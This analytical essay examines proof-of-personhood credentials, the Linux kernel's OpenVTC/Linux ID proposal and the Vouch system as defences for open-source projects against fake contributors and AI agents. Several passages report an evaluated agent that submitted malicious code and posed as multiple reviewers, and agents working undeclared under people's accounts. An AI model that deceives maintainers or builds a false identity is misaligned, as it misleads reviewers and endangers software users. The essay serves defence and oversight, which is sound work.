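Torvalds also wanted every signature to come with a readable explanation of the change, because he thought readability mattered at least as much as cryptography. In 2011, a clear explanation suggested that the patch's author understood the code. Agents now write such explanations in abundance, so while an explanation can still help a reviewer follow the change, it is no longer much evidence that the person who submitted the patch understands it.

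Reviewers' judgement of strangers has suffered more. Corbet says that getting a patch into the kernel is partly an "are you serious?" test, since the project needs people who will stay and maintain what they add. He describes a newcomer who sent a large set of machine-generated patches for the memory-management documentation and didn't answer reviewers' sharp questions. Corbet thought someone who had written that many pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them.

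That newcomer failed the test, and silence under questioning remains a good reason to refuse a patch, but passing has become less informative. Corbet has heard from maintainers who found that a contributor was only relaying their questions to a language model and pasting back the answers. The agent in AISI's evaluation answered objections itself, under more than one name. Gooding concludes that agents can now generate and coordinate contributor history and community feedback, which maintainers routinely use to judge a contribution.

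Familiarity built over years of meetings and shared work is harder to fake, and the kernel's senior developers can probably keep relying on it among themselves. But most projects have no such group, and even the kernel has to admit newcomers. Projects can ask known contributors to vouch for new ones, or rely less on who sent a change and more on reading it. The maintainer in AISI's case closed the pull request because the code was malicious, and did not need to establish what had written it.

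## Proof of personhood and vouching

A maintainer who can't tell whether an agent wrote a patch could instead ask for evidence that a person stands behind the account. A personhood credential would provide this by showing that its holder is a real and unique person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued in *Personhood credentials* that such credentials are urgent because AI programs can increasingly write, talk and browse like people at low cost. One of their examples, which they called speculative, was an agent that infiltrates open-source projects under invented names. Two years later, an agent in AISI's evaluation did something similar.

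Their design relies on two things AI systems cannot do: pass as a person offline and forge modern cryptography. It has two requirements:

- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The issuer checks for earlier credentials at enrolment, and either lets credentials expire or checks from time to time that the original holder still has them.
- The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody can connect these pseudonyms, even if the issuers and services pool their records.

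The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one, and a person could therefore hold a few credentials but not hundreds. They describe three ways for an issuer to recognise someone who applies twice:

| Basis | How the issuer spots a repeat | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Somebody has already used this passport or tax number | About 850 million people have no official identity document |
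| Biometrics | The iris, palm or fingerprint matches an earlier one | The data are sensitive, and others must trust the scanning device |
| Web of trust | Existing holders vouch for the applicant | One person can enrol through two separate circles of friends |

### Proving membership without a name

Suppose Bob enrols with an issuer that accepts passports. His phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer checks his passport and lets him add one public key to a list of valid keys. It records that somebody has used this passport number, but not which key he added.

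Later, Alice's code host wants to know whether Bob is on the list. He could sign a message with his key, but the host would then learn which entry is his and could compare records with other services. He can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know the private key for one of the keys on this list".

A toy version fits on a page. All results are remainders after division by 23, and exponents wrap round at 11, because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1. A private key is a number *x* and the public key is *y* = 2ˣ. With numbers this small anyone can work back from *y* to *x*, while real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. To prove that he knows the private key for a single public key, Bob would do the following:

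1. He picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = 2ʳ.
2. The host replies with a random number *c*, the challenge.
3. Bob answers with *z* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The host accepts if 2ᶻ = *t* · *y*ᶜ.

The answer does not reveal *x*, because the host doesn't know *r*. Someone without *x* can cheat only by knowing *c* in advance. They could then choose *z* first and calculate a *t* that makes the equation true.

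Bob uses this loophole to hide among the other people on the list. He knows his own private key, 3, but not Carol's or Dave's, so he chooses their *c* and *z* in advance and calculates a matching *t* for each. For his own key, he picks *r* = 9 and follows the normal steps. He sends all three values of *t*, and the host replies with a single challenge, 9, which the three values of *c* must add up to. Bob has already chosen 4 for Carol and 2 for Dave, so his own *c* must be 3, and he can answer for that value only because he knows his private key.

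| Key on the list | *y* | *t* | *c* | *z* | 2ᶻ | *t* · *y*ᶜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| Carol | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Dave | 13 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Every row passes, and the host can't tell which one Bob answered with his private key. An impostor with no private key would have to fix all three values of *c* beforehand. In this example, those values would add up to the challenge one time in eleven, and with the large numbers used in practice, almost never. This kind of proof gets longer as the list grows, so a system with millions of members would use a newer method whose proofs stay short.

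The host also needs to notice if Bob signs up twice. For this his phone calculates a nullifier, a number that depends on his private key and the name of the service:

*N* = H(*x*, service)

H is a hash function. The phone proves that it used the private key that matches one of the listed keys. If Bob signs up again, the host gets the same *N* and rejects the signup. Another service gets a different number, and neither can calculate *x* from the number it receives.

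This privacy is a drawback for open source. If every project counts as a separate service, maintainers of one project can't see Bob's good record in another, and they care more about that record than about whether he is human. The proposal for the Linux kernel adds credentials that can show his record across projects.

### The proposal for the Linux kernel

In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, pointed to the xz attack and asked for a way to let developers prove they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. The resulting proposal, known as First Person or Linux ID, has three main parts:

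| Part | What it does | Nearest equivalent in PGP |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised identifier | Points to a document with the holder's current keys | The key itself |
| Relationship credential | Records, under one person's signature, a relationship with another | A signature on someone's key |
| Membership credential | Records, under a community's signature, that someone belongs to it | An entry in the kernel's key repository |

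When Bob and Carol connect, their software creates a new pair of private identifiers for that relationship alone, and each vouches for the other by signing a credential that contains the pair. Affinidi, which builds the software, writes in *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* that these credentials expire after a set time and that the signer can revoke them. An employer, a government or the Linux Foundation could issue the credential showing that Bob is a real person.

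A community then decides whom to admit. OpenVTC's *Verifiable Trust Communities (VTCs)* gives sample rules, such as requiring relationship credentials from three existing members, or at least one person who witnessed the applicant's presence. If Bob meets the community's rule, it issues him a membership credential, which he could show to a different project. The membership credential counts as a personhood credential only if the community gives each person just one.

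Developers would use a program also called OpenVTC. Version 0.2.0, from May 2026, lets them create an identity, exchange credentials and answer requests from a terminal. Its helper for signing Git commits sends each signing request to separate software that holds the keys. The helper refuses requests unless the calling program's name starts with "git" or "ssh-keygen", and it logs every attempt. A coding agent or malware that runs the ordinary Git command would still pass this check.

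OpenVTC says that membership proves somebody is a verified human participant, "not just an account or an agent". Its software does not fully support that claim. According to LF Decentralized Trust, the program that exchanges relationship credentials for a user may be an AI agent. OpenVTC also includes a test service for developers, called robotic-maintainers, that accepts every relationship and issues credentials automatically. A credential from this service would have the same form as one from a careful maintainer.

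### Where the proposal stands

The system's promoters have described its progress differently. *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), LF Decentralized Trust's announcement of a February session with Greg Kroah-Hartman, stated that the credentials "are being implemented to replace" the kernel's web of trust. Affinidi, reporting on its presentation with Kroah-Hartman that month, wrote that Linux ID "is still being explored". Reed and colleagues announced a talk for 7 October 2026 in Prague, with a demonstration meant to show that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt. The goal was for maintainers to review the kernel's own version at their summit there the next day.

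There appears to be no public report of a decision at either event. In September the kernel's instructions, *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, still described the PGP arrangement. They require at least one signature from a developer whose key is already in the repository, although LF Decentralized Trust says two are required.

Use outside demonstrations seems small. In April 2026 the project's main code repositories on GitHub had two to four stars each, a rough measure of interest. The largest trial took place at a one-day conference in February with 200 attendees. LF Decentralized Trust counted over 650 new connections between people and over 250 between people and AI agents, while Affinidi reported 251 "peer-to-peer connections" and 148 relationship credentials. One of the two organizations may have mixed up the categories.

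Kernel developers' reactions are hard to judge from public sources. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which drafted part of the specification, reports that maintainers at a workshop saw promise in the approach. The reception on social media was cooler. When Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks kernel regressions, quoted the plan, another user asked whether it was just PGP's thirty-year-old web of trust. Leemhuis answered that he hadn't cared enough to look deeply into it.

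### Vouching without cryptography

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp and developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released a much simpler system called Vouch in February 2026. It keeps a plain-text file of the people a project trusts. People who are not on the list cannot contribute to the parts of the project that the maintainers have protected, and the maintainers can also "denounce" a user to block them. Contributors vouch for people in a GitHub comment or from the command line. Hashimoto said in the announcement, quoted by *Vouch* (2026), "I'm not the value police for the world," so each project decides who may vouch and on what grounds.

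Vouch protects repositories by making strangers get a maintainer's attention before they submit code. It does not check who they are or whether they are human. The requirement would have slowed the agent Kai Gritun, which would have needed someone to vouch for it in each of 95 repositories. Maintainers still need a basis for deciding whom to vouch for, and a newcomer's introduction is as easy to generate as a patch. Once an account is vouched for, Vouch provides very little protection. Its list contains account names, so it lets in a thief who takes over a vouched account or an undeclared agent working under one.

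Vouch had 3,024 stars and 45 forks in April 2026, according to its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry. That is far more interest than OpenVTC had, but stars do not measure how many projects enforce a list. HN Showcase described Vouch as niche, with Ghostty and a few others using it.

Projects may also use one another's lists (Rudra, 2026, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*). One developer has already built an index from these lists, using a program that finds every such list on GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with more stars (rosslazer, *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*). The next step would be to let projects approve contributors automatically based on this score.

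According to HN Showcase, a vouch's weight follows the logarithm of the project's number of stars. If the score simply adds the weights, a vouch from a project with 10,000 stars counts 9.2 and one from a project with 100 stars counts 4.6, so vouches from two small projects equal one from a large project. An agent that sends tidy patches to dozens of small projects could therefore collect a high score. GnuPG ignores a signature until the user has decided how far to trust the signer, but an automatic score would count vouches from maintainers whom nobody has assessed.

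### Whether a false reputation becomes expensive

The argument for requiring proof of personhood is that agents, and the people who run them, can open as many accounts as they like, but a person can get only a few credentials. If a project gives standing only to accounts backed by a credential, an attacker needs another real person's credential for each additional invented contributor, which makes a false reputation harder to build.

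Accounts that are easy to create are a problem, as the invented reviewers in AISI's evaluation showed. But many attacks need at most one new account, so a limit on accounts per person does not affect them. Kai Gritun built its list of merged patches under a single name, and an attacker who steals a maintainer's login needs no new account.

The number of accounts one person can hold in a project depends on how many credential issuers the project accepts. If it accepts three, one person can hold three accounts. That person could then open a pull request from one account and approve it from the other two, which would satisfy a rule requiring two reviewers. Adler and colleagues suggest choosing issuers whose members overlap little, such as two states that each enrol only their residents. A project could also accept a single issuer for reviewers and several for everyone else.

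Issuers can make mistakes or cheat. People can collect several credentials if an issuer replaces lost ones too readily, but honest people lose access if it is too strict. Adler and colleagues recommend short expiry dates, so that lost or stolen credentials soon stop working. They also warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials. Since a personhood credential hides its holder, outsiders could not tell which credentials on a list of millions belong to invented people. This matters for the kernel proposal because governments are among the possible issuers, and LF Decentralized Trust itself thinks a state was most likely behind the xz attack.

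Criminals could also buy or rent credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people prove their personhood for pay and hand the account to a program. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each of the puzzles that websites use to block bots. A credential should cost more than that, because each person has only a few to sell and loses access to any service that suspends the one they sold. But someone planning to backdoor a package with millions of users might still pay a price that would ruin a spammer.

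### Lending a credential to an agent

Software projects have a more ordinary problem than stolen or sold credentials. Bob proves that he is a person, opens an account and lets his coding agent use it. The credential is genuine and belongs to him, but the account's pull requests come from an agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service will have difficulty detecting this when it happens after sign-up. They suggest watching for signs such as round-the-clock activity, which means the project is again guessing from behaviour.

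The code host could require a new proof with every pull request, and Bob could keep the key on his phone so that the agent cannot use it. But his approval, like a touch on a hardware key, would not show that he has read the code.

Adler and colleagues reply that the credential still limits the scale of the deception. They give the example of a person who lets an AI run a dating profile to deceive others, and who reaches far fewer victims with one verified profile than with hundreds. This is a good answer for dating sites and social media, where the harm grows with the number of accounts, but it is weaker for a software library, where a single trusted account can publish a release to every user.

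A lent credential still preserves some accountability. If Bob's agent sends malicious or careless patches, the project can block the nullifier, and he cannot return with a new account and the same credential. Adler and colleagues also propose that people lend openly, so that a declared agent could prove that a real person answers for it without naming that person. They expect agents without such backing to look untrustworthy by comparison. LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *OpenVTC* includes a similar function, called proof of control, for agents that act for a person or an organisation. However, this comparison does not expose an agent that uses Bob's account without saying so, because its activity appears to be Bob's.

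### People without an issuer, and Jia Tan

Requiring proof of personhood would burden some honest contributors. Refugees often lack documents, some people object to having their irises scanned, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. A contributor who writes under a pseudonym may not believe that the system hides their name, even if the mathematics is sound. A project can offer these people another way in, such as vouching, but attackers can use it too.

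Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan in the xz attack might well have obtained a proof-of-personhood credential, since they needed only one and could presumably have found a real person to enrol. A well-designed credential would then have hidden that person's name and country from Lasse Collin, the xz maintainer. Reed and colleagues also cite North Korean developers who take jobs under false identities as a reason for their system. Those developers are real people, so proof of personhood alone would admit them too.

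The accounts that supported Jia Tan are a better argument for the credentials, because "Jigar Kumar", "Dennis Ens" and "Hans Jansen" would have needed three more. Kumar and Ens only wrote to a mailing list, so the rule would have had to cover messages as well as code, or Collin would have had to give less weight to complaints from unverified senders. That might have relieved some of the pressure on him. A lone attacker would have found it hard to find four people to hold the credentials, though a state agency could have used its own staff.

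An attacker would have to do more to get the relationship credentials. If the rules had required an in-person meeting, someone would have had to appear as Jia Tan and risk being recognised later. But Collin already regarded Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer and would surely have signed. Glenn Gore, Affinidi's chief executive, said of the system at the February summit that "it just raises the cost".

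### Compared with the old web of trust

The proposal deals with several of the reasons why few people used PGP's web of trust:

| Problem with PGP's web of trust | Under the kernel proposal |
|---|---|
| People compared fingerprints and signed keys by hand | Software exchanges credentials on the spot |
| The graph of who knew whom had to be public | Each relationship has its own private identifiers |
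| A new key started with no signatures | The identifier stays the same when the key changes |
| Anyone could attach signatures to someone else's key on the keyservers | Holders keep their own credentials and choose which to show |
| Each user had to decide whom to trust | The community sets one policy for its members |
| Few people checked the result | No change |

Some of the old effort has shifted to new tasks, since a developer must set up the software, publish an identity document on a web domain and protect another set of keys. Current members of the kernel's web of trust can start more easily because they can import keys of one common type.

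Easier signing may also make each signature worth less. *Establishing First Person Digital Trust* (2025), an essay in favour of the new credentials, uses a story to explain why key-signing parties failed. Alice meets Bob at a conference and signs his key, mostly out of politeness. Weeks later she barely remembers him and has no idea whether to trust his key. An app does not solve that problem. At the February trial, 200 people made 650 connections in a day. With two people in each connection, that is about 6.5 per person, and few of them can have known each other well enough to vouch for each other's code. The sample rule that asks for three relationship credentials would be easy to meet after one such conference.

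The remaining obstacle is that someone needs a reason to check signatures or credentials. PyPI's users had little use for PGP signatures, while Maven Central's developers kept signing because the registry required it. Vouch has an advantage because the project's own workflow checks contributors and rejects those who haven't been vouched for. The kernel could do the same by requiring a membership credential for a kernel.org account, but Torvalds already recognises the keys of the people whose work he merges, so he would gain little from proof that they are human. Small projects like xz have more to gain. OpenVTC's developers plan a version that such projects can install easily, but an overworked maintainer would still have to run it, choose a policy and decide whom to admit.
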